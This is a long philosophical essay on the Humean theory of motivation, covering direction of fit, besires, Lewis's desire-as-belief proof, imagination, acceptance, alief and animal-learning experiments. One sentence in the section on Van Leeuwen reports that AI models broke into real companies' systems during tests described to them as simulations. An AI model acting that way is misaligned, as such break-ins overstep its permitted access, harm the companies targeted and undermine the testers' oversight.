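Some Humeans defend only the claim that every action has a desire behind it. But Sinhababu thinks that if beliefs could produce new desires through reasoning, reason would be the master of the passions even though a desire was behind every action. He presents both of his claims as facts about human psychology and allows that other possible agents might work differently.

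In a 1987 paper, "The Humean Theory of Motivation", Michael Smith tried to show that desire is necessary by considering what motivation is. His argument has three steps:

- A person who has a motivating reason has a goal.
- To have a goal is to be in a state that the world is to fit, like the shopper's list in Anscombe's story and unlike the detective's.
- To be in a state of that kind is to have a desire.

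Smith concludes that a motivating reason always includes a desire, and that a belief can't take the desire's place because beliefs have the opposite direction of fit. This conclusion is only about what moves people, not about which facts count in favour of an action.

### Does direction of fit settle the matter?

The weak point in Smith's argument is the claim that only desires are like the shopper's list. Suppose a woman believes she ought to visit her mother in hospital, and sets off. A Humean will say that she also wants to do what she ought to do, or wants her mother to have company. An anti-Humean will say that her belief gave her the goal. Smith's argument cannot show which of them is right, because he assumes that no belief could give anyone a goal, which is the point in dispute. Pettit (1987) concluded in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* that Smith had neither identified the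 central issue nor settled it in the Humeans' favour.

Smith's restatement of direction of fit, in terms of what each state tends to do, doesn't help. Like other beliefs, the woman's belief that she ought to go tends to disappear if she learns that she has no such duty, perhaps because her mother has asked to be left alone. It might also dispose her to go. These tendencies don't conflict, because one concerns whether she ought to go and the other concerns whether she goes.

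Philosophers call a state that is both a belief and a desire a "besire". In *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment*, Park defines it as a single state made up of a belief and a desire to act as if that belief is true. Smith thought besires were incoherent because no state could have both directions of fit. Holton answers that this confuses what the state is meant to match with what the world is meant to match. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, rather than a world in which racism is no longer wrong.

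That leaves Humeans with an appeal to simplicity, which Holton takes to be what remains of Smith's case. If a separate belief and desire can explain everything a besire would, there is no need to add besires. Park argues more directly that a change in someone's bodily condition can end the desire while the belief survives, so the two must have been distinct states. Exhaustion might have this effect. After a double shift, the woman may still think she ought to go to the hospital but no longer have any desire to go.

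A defender of besires could reply that the pull remains but her tiredness is stronger, or that she has lost the besire and now has an ordinary belief with the same content. It is hard to think of an observation that would rule out either description. In *Appetitive besires and the fuss about fit*, Swartzer (2013) defends besires without relying on moral examples by considering the hypothesis that appetites are a kind of perceptual experience. If feeling thirsty partly involves perceiving how things are, a state with both directions of fit may be quite ordinary.

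### How much does "desire" cover?

Like desires, hopes and wishes are states that the world is supposed to fit, and Smith was willing to replace "desire" with Davidson's broader term "pro attitude" to include them. Holton warns that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action involves a desire by definition.

In *Moral Motivation*, Huemer lists four kinds of motivation: appetites such as hunger, emotions such as fear, prudence, and concern for what is good or right overall. If "desire" covers all four, the Humean claim is trivial. Huemer thinks the word ordinarily covers only appetites and emotions, which makes the claim false, because people sometimes don't do what they want to do when they judge it unwise or unjust.

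Huemer also tries to explain why the Humean theory seems plausible. A traveller at Union Station believes that the airport train is about to leave. This belief doesn't favour boarding the train unless he has some reason to get to the airport. But if he believes that going to the airport would be good, that belief does favour boarding. Huemer thinks Humeans wrongly generalise from beliefs about things like train times to beliefs about value. He is right that these beliefs differ, but a belief can favour an action without moving anyone to perform it. A tourist may believe that a museum is well worth visiting and feel no wish to go.

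*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) gives anti-Humeans a sharper example. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is affable, fair-minded and an old friend of one of the voters. Meane is the opposite but a little better at philosophy. Neiss's friend reluctantly votes for Meane because he believes that hiring Meane would, all things considered, be good. Lewis replies that the voter had a desire to hire the best candidate. It was a cold desire, without the enthusiasm he felt for Neiss, but Humeans never said that only warm desires can move people.

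Sinhababu distinguishes such a cold desire from the belief that hiring Meane would be good by describing what desires do besides causing action. When someone desires a thing, she feels pleasure if it becomes more likely and displeasure if it becomes less likely. She attends to whatever she associates with it. A vivid image of it strengthens her feelings and, to a smaller degree, her motivation. Sinhababu counts aversions as desires too, although satisfying them brings relief instead of delight. A motivation could in principle lack these further effects, so evidence could count against his version of the Humean theory, which is therefore not trivial.

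Hume illustrates the effect of vividness with a story from ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of all the other Greek states, and he explained it only to Aristides, whom everyone trusted. Aristides reported that the plan would be very advantageous and terribly unjust, and the Athenians unanimously rejected it. They had only a general idea of the advantage, and Hume thought they might have voted differently if they could have pictured themselves ruling the sea, so he didn't take the vote to show how much they loved justice. If he was right, how strongly they were motivated depended on more than their belief that the plan would benefit them. But the case isn't a clean test, because hearing the plan would also have given them new beliefs.

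Sinhababu's *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018) also tests the Humean theory, on which beliefs move no one without a desire, against the feeling of obligation. Someone who takes promises seriously becomes anxious when it looks as if she will have to break one. She thinks about the person she made it to and about ways of keeping it, and she is relieved if she finds one. If she has to break it after all, she will feel worse when she is looking that person in the eye. These are the effects of an aversion. An anti-Humean can say that her belief about her duty produces them without any desire. Sinhababu replies that the Humean theory is simpler, because everyone already needs desires to explain hunger, and the anti-Humean must also give beliefs all the effects of desires.

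What people say about their desires is an unreliable guide to what they desire. Gregory points out in *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* that someone may deny that she wants to go to work and mean only that she gets no pleasure from it. If pressed, she would agree that she wants to go so that she can pay the rent. This weakens Huemer's appeal to the ordinary use of the word.

A harder case for Sinhababu is Holton's example of a man who compulsively switches on every radio he finds and gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. Many people would hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. If he switches them on intentionally, it looks as if someone can act without the feelings Sinhababu associates with desire. A Humean may answer that compulsive behaviour is not intentional, but that is controversial.

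### Desires that come from beliefs

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel granted that there is a desire behind every intentional action but argued that this does not support the Humean view. He distinguished unmotivated desires, which people start from when they deliberate, from motivated ones, which they reach by deliberating. For example, a man who wants a good time tonight may decide on a film and so come to want to go to the cinema. Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel* sets out Nagel's argument and its influence.

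Nagel thought that people sometimes act without being moved by any unmotivated desire. Philippa Foot, who adopted his argument, gave the example of someone who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He does want to avoid being hungry, but according to Nagel, this follows logically from the fact that the thought of tomorrow's hunger moved him to shop. The desire need not have helped to cause his action.

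John McDowell calls such a desire "consequential" on the agent's acting for the reason he did, and thinks that the agent's view of the facts can be enough to motivate him. Jonathan Dancy once went further and held that all desires are consequential in this sense and that none helps produce action. According to Pigden, Dancy gave no explicit argument for this "pure" theory and relied on Nagel's.

Pigden replies that if John is a son, it follows that he has or has had parents, but his parents were still among his causes. Similarly, if the shopper's acting for that reason implies that he wanted to avoid hunger, that may be because we count people as acting for such a reason only when a desire of this kind helped cause the action. This reply to Nagel's argument seems decisive. It removes Nagel's reason for thinking that the shopper's desire need not have been a cause, though it does not prove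 that the desire was one.

Pigden himself doubts that the connection is logical. He thinks of a desire as the basis of a family of dispositions. If the shopper wants to avoid hunger tomorrow, he will also tend to accept an invitation to dinner tomorrow, or to borrow money if he has lost his wallet. We can conceive of a man who shops for tomorrow's food but has none of these other tendencies, although he would be very odd and perhaps deeply irrational. This suggests that we can find out whether somebody has a desire by seeing what else he would do for the same end. An anti-Humean might answer that the belief that hunger would be bad could support the same family of dispositions.

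McDowell has a further reason for rejecting the Humean picture, based on what it is like to be a good person. He compares kindness to a perceptual capacity. When a kind person meets someone in trouble, she sees that the situation calls for help, and anyone who saw it as she does would have to see a reason to help. On the Humean account, a callous person may perceive exactly the same thing, and the kind person differs in also wanting others not to suffer. McDowell finds it implausible that what moves her is a neutral perception plus a separate desire, like hunger.

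Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, defends comparing the wish to help with hunger. He imagines a hungry person looking at ripe strawberries and a kind person looking at a pedestrian with a broken leg. The hungry person thinks about how to buy the fruit and gets impatient with a slow queue. The kind person thinks about how to call an ambulance and gets impatient with a phone that is slow to start up. The sight of the strawberries strengthens the hunger, and the injured man's moans strengthen the wish to help. People who have just eaten don't react this way to the strawberries, nor do callous people to the injured man.

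Sinhababu makes a similar reply to a case of Stephen Darwall's. In this case, a woman called Roberta learns about other people's suffering, feels shock and dismay, and forms a desire to help. Darwall thought her new desire came from her beliefs alone. Sinhababu takes her dismay as evidence that she was already averse to suffering. This is plausible for most real people, but she would have the same feelings if learning about suffering had created the aversion, so her dismay alone does not show that she had the aversion beforehand.

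McDowell also argues that when duty requires a truly courageous person to face danger, she doesn't see the danger as a reason to run away, not even as one that her duty outweighs. He thinks only a perceptual account can explain this. Sinhababu's explanation is that people stop weighing options they know they won't pursue. This would be true of many ordinary choices too, so a desire to do the right thing might silence competing considerations without any special kind of perception.

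### Lewis's proof against equating desire with belief

An anti-Humean might hope that a rule links belief and desire, so that a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she is confident that it would be good. Lewis called this the Desire-as-Belief thesis and argued that it conflicts with the standard rules for changing one's mind. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) lays out the simpler of Lewis's two proofs.

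Let A be some claim, such as "The department will hire Meane", and let V(A) be how much the voter desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis ignores degrees of goodness, so that A is either good or not. The thesis is then

V(A) = P(A is good).

Lewis adds a second premise, that learning that A is true does not change how much a person desires A. "Desire" here means roughly how welcome A is, and a person judging that already considers what things would be like if A were true. The premise sounds wrong if desiring something means still hoping to get it.

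If the thesis holds at all times, it also holds after the voter has learned that A is true. Her degree of desire will then equal the probability that A is good given A, which philosophers write as P(A is good | A). Since learning A was not supposed to change her desire, it follows that

P(A is good | A) = P(A is good).

The truth of A must never be evidence for or against its being good. A person's opinions might start out this way, but ordinary learning can make the two dependent. Suppose the voter gives probability 0.5 to the claim that the department will hire Meane and 0.5 to the claim that hiring Meane would be good, and treats the claims as independent. A colleague who knows whether each claim is true then tells her only that at least one is. She rules out the case in which both are false and still considers the other three equally likely.

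| Possibility | Before | After the colleague's remark |
|---|---|---|
| They hire Meane, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They hire Meane, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They do not hire Meane, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They do not hire Meane, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that hiring Meane is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But given that the department hires Meane, the probability is still 1/2, because hiring is good in one of the two remaining cases where it happens. According to the thesis, the voter's desire should now be 2/3 and should fall to 1/2 if she learns that the department has hired Meane, but according to Lewis's second premise, learning this should not change her desire. Lewis would not give up the standard rule for updating probabilities, so he rejected the thesis. Hájek and Pettit (2004) add in *Desire Beyond Belief* that weaker versions,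 on which desire is only nearly equal or proportional to belief, fail in the same way.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, object to the premise that learning that A is true never changes how much a person desires A. The example supports their objection. The colleague's remark made the voter more confident that hiring Meane would be good, because if the department was not going to hire Meane, the remark could be true only if doing so would be good. When she learns that the department has hired Meane, the hiring alone makes the remark true, so the remark no longer supports the view that the hiring is good. It seems sensible for her to think less well of the hiring than she did before.

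Bradley and List show that there is no contradiction when facts and values are uncorrelated. They treat each possible state of the world as a pair, with all the non-evaluative facts in one part and all the evaluative facts in the other, and calculate the pair's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its two parts. Learning a purely non-evaluative fact then never changes anyone's opinions about value, so the thesis and Lewis's premise can both hold. The colleague's remark doesn't fit this pattern because it mixes fact and value. Few people's opinions about fact and value are independent in this way. Learning that a careful committee chose Meane, for example, is some evidence that the choice was good. The objection to Lewis's premise therefore matters more in practice than the special case in which the premise holds. Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*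 that the premise even conflicts with the version of decision theory that Lewis assumed.

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it holds the claim "A is good" fixed while the person's state of mind changes. On some ethical theories, the meaning of that claim depends on the speaker's state of mind. G. E. Moore described one, subjectivism, on which someone who calls an outcome good is saying that she approves of it. Another is the theory that the right action is the one with the best expected results according to the agent's own degrees of belief. On that theory, whether the bridge is the right route for the driver in the first section depends partly on how confident she is that it is open. If her confidence changes, the conditions under which "the bridge is the right route for her" is true change too. Her desire to take the bridge may then continue to match her belief that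 it is right.

Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new claim for each state of mind, we can nearly always find one whose probability happens to match the person's desire, but we have no reason to think it is the claim that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that we can use well-established ethical theories to choose the claim in a principled way.

Hájek and Pettit's proposal makes disagreement harder to understand. If one voter calls the appointment good and another denies it, they seem to contradict each other, but according to subjectivism each is describing his own attitude. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they share an outlook can take the difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. This works better for rightness than for goodness, since two drivers who disagree about the right route may have different information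 about the bridge.

Campbell argues that a defender of the thesis should never have accepted the table. From the thesis and the usual rule for averaging values, he derives that a person's confidence that A is good must equal her confidence that something good happens given A. Learning that A is true could then make no difference to her confidence that A is good. In the table, however, "hiring Meane is good" is a separate claim that might be true or false whoever is appointed. Campbell admits that Lewis had another argument, from earlier work in which Lewis tried to show that the probability of a single claim cannot systematically match a conditional probability. Philosophers dispute that result as well.

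In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) recommends a different formula, on which a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. This is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept it. Both can, because it doesn't settle whether people want things because they think them good or think things good because they want them. Lewis's proof, if its second premise is sound, refutes one precise way of tying desires to beliefs, but it leaves open whether a belief can ever move someone without a separate desire.

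### Moral belief without motivation

The dispute matters most to philosophers when the belief is moral. Sinhababu describes a puzzle that Smith made famous. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs, since people argue about whether they are true. They also seem able to move people by themselves. But if the Humean theory is right, no belief can move anyone by itself, so one of these three claims must be false.

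Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely makes a normative judgement necessarily has some motivation to act on it, while externalists hold that she may have none (*Normative Judgments, Motivation and Evolution*). In *The Moral Problem*, Smith tried to be both an internalist and a Humean. On Holton's summary, Smith holds that to judge an action good is to judge that one would desire to perform it if fully rational, and that a rational person will come to desire what she believes she would desire if rational. Sinhababu objects that this lets beliefs create desires without the help of an earlier desire, which the Humean claim about reasoning rules out.

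Sinhababu rejects internalism. On his account, moral beliefs usually come from feelings, much as the belief that a lemon is yellow comes from the experience of seeing yellow. Thinking about telling a lie makes someone feel guilty, and the guilt leads her to believe that the lie would be wrong. The emotional disposition behind the guilt also motivates her not to lie. The belief and the motivation usually occur together because they have a common source, although neither has to cause the other. She may also have a general desire not to do wrong, which can combine with the belief that lying is wrong to motivate her.

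If internalism is true of all moral judgements, there can be no amoralists, people who sincerely judge that stealing is wrong but have no inclination to avoid it. Externalists find such a person easy to imagine. Internalists reply that this person does not really judge stealing wrong and only reports what other people call wrong. Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who uses colour words reliably with the help of a machine, but whose grasp of colour is still open to question. Each side describes the imaginary amoralist to suit its own theory, so the example cannot settle the dispute. Sinhababu notes that psychopaths have trouble with moral concepts as well as with motivation, so they are not a clear real-life example either.

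The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that a better test comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. Adults who suffer this damage often keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules but manage their lives badly. One patient, known as EVR, did well on a standard test of moral reasoning after surgeons had removed a brain tumour. Healthy people sweat slightly when they look at pictures of disasters or mutilated bodies, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity. Patients like EVR typically showed no such response when they simply looked at the pictures.

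Roskies took the missing response as evidence that these patients lacked motivation, and concluded that they make sincere moral judgements that do not move them. They had learned what "wrong" means before their injuries, so it would be strange to say they had never understood it.

Her critics question each part of this. A weak bodily response to a picture does not show that a patient has no inclination to keep a promise or tell the truth. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine point out that many of the patients' problems involve poor planning and imprudence rather than clear cases of doing what they judge to be wrong. They also distinguish judging a hypothetical dilemma from judging, in a real situation, that one ought to do something now. Internalists are mainly concerned with the second kind of judgement, which the patients may fail to make. Later experiments suggested that the patients' verdicts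 on dilemmas are not entirely normal either. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that patients with this damage were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several others.

Some internalists, including Smith, claim only that a moral judgement motivates a person insofar as she is practically rational. They can say that the injury has damaged the patients' practical rationality. Roskies thought this qualification made internalism much less interesting, and it would make internalism empty if the only sign of irrationality were the lack of motivation itself. But the patients also have trouble planning, which is some independent evidence that their practical reasoning has suffered.

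Even if Roskies is right about the patients, their cases don't prove the Humean view. A moral belief that remains without any motivation is not a besire, and it is a counterexample to the claim that moral beliefs always motivate. But it doesn't show how moral beliefs move people without brain injuries. The injury might have removed a desire that the belief needed in order to motivate, or broken a direct link between belief and action. In either case, the patient would know that an act was wrong but feel no motivation to avoid it.

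## Which other states guide action the way beliefs do?

If beliefs generally need desires to move anyone, desires might also work with states other than beliefs. For example, a boy pretending to be a thirsty elephant hangs his arm over a chair, as an elephant would hang its trunk over a pail of water. He knows that he is a boy and that the chair is a chair, yet he does what would get him a drink if he were an elephant and the chair were a pail.

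The philosopher David Velleman used this example to argue against the motivational view of belief. On that view, a state counts as a belief if it disposes a person to act in ways that would satisfy his desires if its content were true. The boy's imagining seems to do this, but nobody would call it a belief. Velleman concluded that a state's power to motivate cannot be what makes it a belief.

### Does imagining move people as belief does?

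The Harvard course handout *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011) gives other examples from Velleman of people acting on what they imagine. Someone imagines talking to his boss and makes a rude remark about a report out loud. Someone who has made a mistake pictures his head as a faulty machine and smacks it. In a case from Hume, a man hanging at a great height in a metal cage knows that it will hold him, but he imagines falling and clings to the bars. Velleman's explanation is that believing, assuming and imagining are all ways of regarding a claim as true, and that anyone who regards a claim as true is disposed to behave as if it were.

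On his view, belief differs from these other states in how people come to have it and how they give it up. A debater may assume a claim for the sake of argument and drop it afterwards, whether or not it is true. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, hold that beliefs respond to evidence in ways that tend to make them true, and that a belief is correct only if it is true. Someone who wonders whether to believe that it is raining can only answer by asking whether it is raining, but that answer doesn't settle whether to imagine that it is raining.

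An obvious objection to the view that imagining moves people in the same way as believing is that adults who imagine a bear on the table do not run away. Velleman replied that they also believe there is no bear, and that this belief counteracts the imagining. But if both moved people in the same way, it would be hard to explain why the belief so regularly overrides the imagining. Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, describes a young man called Josh who inherits one of his uncle's two houses, one with an ocean view and the other inland, in an area with a rat problem. If Josh gets the beach house, he believes he will have the view and imagines having the rats. If he gets the inland house, he believes he will have the rats and imagines the view. He has the same thoughts either way, but he looks for deals on surfboards in the first case and for an exterminator in the second.

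So believing and imagining do not have the same effects on behaviour overall. Velleman could still be right that an imagining sometimes combines with a desire to motivate action, just as a belief would, and pretence is his best evidence for that.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tried to explain pretence with beliefs and desires alone. On their account, the boy's imaginings give him conditional beliefs, such as the belief that if he were an elephant, he would lower his trunk into the pail. He also wants to behave much as he would if he were an elephant, and the belief and desire together lead him to move his arm. Similarly, if Nichols has been walking about jerkily and saying "Chugga chugga, choo choo", Stich might copy him because he believes that Nichols did this and wants to do something similar.

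Velleman thought that accounts of this kind made children sound depressingly unchildlike, since the boy would be staging an appearance without ever entering into the game. They also make it puzzling that children pretend better than adults, who better understand the difference between fact and fiction. Van Leeuwen objects to the content of the conditional beliefs. He can pretend to be a student who gets a bad grade and shoots the professor with a pen, but he has never believed that he would shoot anyone over a grade. Nichols and Stich had run into the same problem in their own experiments, where a man pretending to be a waiter pretended to decapitate a diner.

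*Believing Where the Action Is*, a reply to Van Leeuwen, concedes this point but still gives beliefs the central role in pretence. Readers have beliefs about what is true in a story, for instance that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, and players could similarly have beliefs about what is true in their game. If the rules allow embellishment, two people pretending to fight a duel can suddenly mount pterodactyls, and both will keep track of the change. This avoids the problem of the murderous student. However, these "fictional beliefs" are true or false according to the game rather than the world, and they look a good deal like imaginings.

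A different defence of the motivational view accepts that the boy acts on his imaginings but denies that they move him as beliefs would. O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, points out that a child can daydream about being an elephant on the plains of Africa without moving. To act out the daydream, he has to want to do so and to connect it with things he can reach, so that his arm stands for the trunk and the chair for the pail. He also needs to believe that he has an arm and that there is a chair in front of him.

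Velleman might answer that the relevant imaginings are already about real things, as when the boy imagines that his own arm is a trunk. O'Brien replies that the matching belief would have very different effects. If she came to believe that she was an elephant, she would resign from her job, break the news to her family and buy a new bed.

Imaginings need help from other beliefs to produce action, but that alone doesn't distinguish them from beliefs, because ordinary beliefs need it too. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge won't get a beer if he has no idea where the fridge is. O'Brien argues instead that an imagining needs some belief before it can produce an action, whereas a belief does not need an imagining. She still doesn't accept the motivational view, because there might be states more primitive than beliefs that guide action in the same way without the person regarding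 anything as true.

### Acceptance and the "practical ground"

Outside games, adults also act on things they do not believe. The philosopher Michael Bratman used the term "acceptance in a context" for taking a claim for granted in one setting, whether or not one believes it. A builder drawing up a budget may accept that he will get no good deals on materials, although he suspects he will, because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. In casual conversation he says what he really expects. Someone planning a busy day may accept that a bookshop has the book she wants, just to keep the plan manageable, but she would not rely on this when reviewing the shop's philosophy section.

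For Bratman, beliefs are the default background to a person's planning in every context, and acceptances adjust that background in one context only. Van Leeuwen adds that something must tell the builder which context he is in. Being in a budget meeting has no effect on his reasoning unless he realises that he is in one. Van Leeuwen calls belief the "practical ground" of acceptance, imagining and other such attitudes, and by this he means three things:

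- Beliefs can influence what a person does in any setting, while the other attitude influences it only in a particular kind of setting.
- Her beliefs represent which setting she is in.
- When she chooses to act on the other attitude, she makes that choice on the basis of her beliefs.

Van Leeuwen illustrates this with a game from his childhood. He and his friend Chris were pretending to be heroes in a magical kingdom, with sticks for swords. He imagined a monster in front of him and stabbed it. Then Chris, who was crossing a muddy field, shouted that he was stuck. Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. "No, I'm really stuck," said Chris, and Van Leeuwen forgot about the monsters and went to pull his friend's boot out of the mud. Once Chris was free, they went back to their game.

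The boy's beliefs affected what he did even while he was playing. He suggested magic partly because he believed that the mud was real and did not want to walk into it. He stabbed at the air because he believed they were playing, and he would not have done so if he had imagined the same monster in church. When he stopped believing that Chris's trouble was part of the game, he stopped acting on what he imagined. To go back to the monsters, he had to believe that Chris was free, not just imagine it.

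Van Leeuwen also offers a more general argument. Imaginings affect action only if the agent represents herself as being in the right setting. If this representation also affected action only in certain settings, she would need another representation that she was in one of those, and so on without end. People have finite minds, so some of their representations must affect action in every setting, and Van Leeuwen identifies these with beliefs.

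If Van Leeuwen is right, Velleman was too quick to conclude that only the aim of truth can distinguish belief from imagining, because a fuller description of how beliefs affect action can also distinguish them. Van Leeuwen suspects that beliefs do aim at truth in some sense, but thinks this needs a separate argument. His account also applies beyond games. A liar relies on her beliefs to keep track of which story she has told to whom. Van Leeuwen suggests that some churchgoers have an attitude to Christian doctrine that guides them only when they believe they are in church, an idea he later developed in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*. Whether an agent is right about the setting also matters, as when AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests that the testers had described to them as simulations.

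Van Leeuwen interviewed a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had felt she had to say prayers in sequences of five to keep her family from harm. She said she knew that nothing would happen if she didn't, yet she felt compelled to go on. Her obsessive thoughts affected her behaviour much as beliefs do, and they weren't confined to one setting, as pretending is to a game or an assumption is to a budget. Van Leeuwen guesses that such thoughts play only part of the role of a belief, and he leaves it to psychologists to find out which part.

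A 2026 conference paper, *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action*, renews O'Brien's objection, arguing that nobody has yet shown that imaginings motivate without the help of beliefs. In later work, Van Leeuwen appealed to mental images. Someone playing a monkey that has found a banana may picture a monkey jumping and screaming, and copy the picture without any reasoning. The paper answers that an image might well guide the jumping but can't explain why it began, since people often picture themselves in Spain without going there. Nor does the image explain why the player chose this way of acting out what she imagined. The philosopher Anna Ichino proposed that imaginings move people when they believe that, for the purposes of the game, they may treat what they imagine as true. According to the paper, this proposal again relies on beliefs to connect imagining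 to action.

The paper proposes that people act when they endorse a way of acting as likely to get them what they want, and that this endorsement may be a feeling of certainty instead of a belief. Suppose a woman is sketching her dog for a friend, who frowns at the drawing. She loses the feeling that she is going about it the right way and tries something else, even though she still believes the sketch is accurate. The example is not very persuasive, because she has presumably also come to believe that her friend doesn't recognise the dog, and that belief would be enough to make her try something else.

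Much of this dispute depends on what "directly" means. Both sides can agree that the boy with the stick would have kept still if he hadn't believed he was playing, and that he stabbed where he did because he imagined the monster there. His belief explains why he acted on his imaginings at all, and what he imagined explains the details of what he did.

### Alief

Hume's man in the cage is harder to explain this way, because he does not seem to choose to cling to the bars. Van Leeuwen suspects that the sight of the ground far below triggers a reflex. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, treats a similar reaction as a sign of a kind of mental state that philosophers had overlooked.

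Gendler's main example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. When it opened in 2007, a reporter watched a woman cling to the side with one hand and to a security guard with the other, not daring to move to the middle. Gendler thinks even the visitors who walk confidently to the middle are in two mental states at once. They believe the glass will hold, or they would not have stepped onto it, but they "alieve" that they are very high up in a dangerous place and should get off.

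Gendler defines an alief as a cluster of associations that something in a person's surroundings or thoughts can trigger. It typically includes a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move in a certain way. On the Skywalk, these are the apparent cliff edge, fear and the urge to retreat. She holds that an alief prompts behaviour by itself, whereas a belief does so together with a desire.

Gendler argues that more familiar states do not explain such cases. The visitors are not deceiving themselves, since they readily say that the walkway is safe and would bet on it. Nor are they taking a small risk and hoping for the best. If a man who shrieks at the slime in a horror film were doing that, he would leave the cinema relieved that it had stayed on the screen, and he doesn't. Forgetting doesn't explain Gendler's lapse on a work trip, either. She had left her wallet at home and borrowed cash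 from a friend. While explaining that she had no wallet, she was searching her bag for it so that she could put the money away.

Gendler also relies on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. People who had just eaten a piece of fudge were reluctant to eat more of the same fudge shaped like dog faeces. In another study, participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labelled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide", choosing which was which. They were reluctant to eat from the bottle marked "sodium cyanide". In a follow-up, the second label read "not sodium cyanide", and people still tended to avoid that bottle. Gendler takes this to show that an alief need not involve regarding anything as true, even in imagination. The word "cyanide" is enough to trigger the associations, even when it follows "not".

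Her critics doubt that any of this requires a new kind of state. *Against Alief* presents a dilemma. If an alief can have the kind of content a sentence expresses, it is hard to tell apart from a belief. Someone who believes there is a tiger in her bed also represents the tiger, feels afraid and gets ready to run. If an alief contains only associations, it cannot explain what people do. The associations "cyanide, dangerous, avoid" don't specify what to avoid. People hesitate over one bottle and not the other, so something in their minds has to connect the danger with that bottle.

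Glüer and Wikforss argue that if people do things intentionally because of their aliefs, then aliefs look like irrational beliefs, but if aliefs work in some quite different way, what they cause may not be intentional action. Thompson thinks that belief and other familiar states can together explain the puzzling cases. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler says. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) says that people whose behaviour conflicts with what they sincerely say are in between believing and not believing.

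The woman on the Skywalk doesn't seem simply to believe that the glass is unsafe. If she did, we would expect her to warn other visitors and keep her children off it. Her fear has few such effects, and knowing how strong the glass is does little to calm it. Even so, Gendler's examples may not all involve the same kind of state. The Skywalk produces a mismatch between visitors' sight and their sense of balance, and it could frighten someone who had never been anywhere high before. Gendler's search for her wallet looks more like a habit, a movement she had made many times when someone handed her money.

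### How experiments separate belief-guided action from habit

In a later version of *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Ben learns from an email that a bridge on his usual route is closed. He realises at once that he will have to go another way, but he finds himself driving towards the bridge the next day and again the day after. He behaves just like a driver who believes the bridge is open. An observer can tell the two apart only by changing something relevant to the belief or the desire and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

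A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food and represents pressing as a way to get it. Alternatively, earlier rewards may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement, so that the rat presses without representing what will follow. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that distinguishes these explanations by devaluing the food. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet and received a second kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then let the rats eat one of the two kinds and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. Some rats developed an aversion to the pellets they had earned, and others to the free ones.

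The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. Those with an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less than those with an aversion to the free ones. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not have been learning then that pressing led to something nasty. Illness in general could not explain the difference either, because both groups had been ill. The rats seem to have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had later learned about the food. If they had learned only a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, the two groups would have pressed equally often.

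The other test breaks the connection between the act and its outcome. In an experiment by Lynn Hammond in 1980, thirsty rats had a 5 per cent chance of receiving water for each second in which they pressed a lever, and no chance in other seconds. Once they were pressing steadily, Hammond made water just as likely in the seconds when they did not press:

P(water | press) = P(water | no press) = 0.05.

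Water still followed pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer made water more likely, and the rats pressed much less.

In their 1990 paper "The Intentionality of Animal Action", Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed that an animal's behaviour must pass both kinds of test before we explain it by a belief and a desire. The test for desire changes the value of the outcome, and the test for belief changes what the act leads to. They argued that a chick walking towards food may fail the second test, even though it looks purposeful. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl moved away from chicks twice as fast as they approached it and came towards them when they walked away. The chicks could have eaten by retreating, but they mostly kept chasing the bowl.

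This failure is weaker evidence than the rats' success. A chick that believed walking towards food brings the food closer would have had a lifetime of evidence for that belief, and might need more than a few sessions in a very strange environment to give it up. People, too, can be slow to abandon a method that has always worked. When an animal does adjust, its behaviour is much harder to explain without supposing that the animal represents what its action leads to.

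The same animal can also pass the devaluation test early in training and fail it later. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned only 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the food had made them ill. Rats that had earned 500 learned to avoid the pellets, but they kept pressing the lever, which no longer delivered any, about as often as rats that still liked the food. Ben may be in a similar position after years of driving to work over the same bridge. He remembers the email as soon as he sees the bridge, but by then he has already gone the wrong way.

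## How closely does people's behaviour follow their beliefs?

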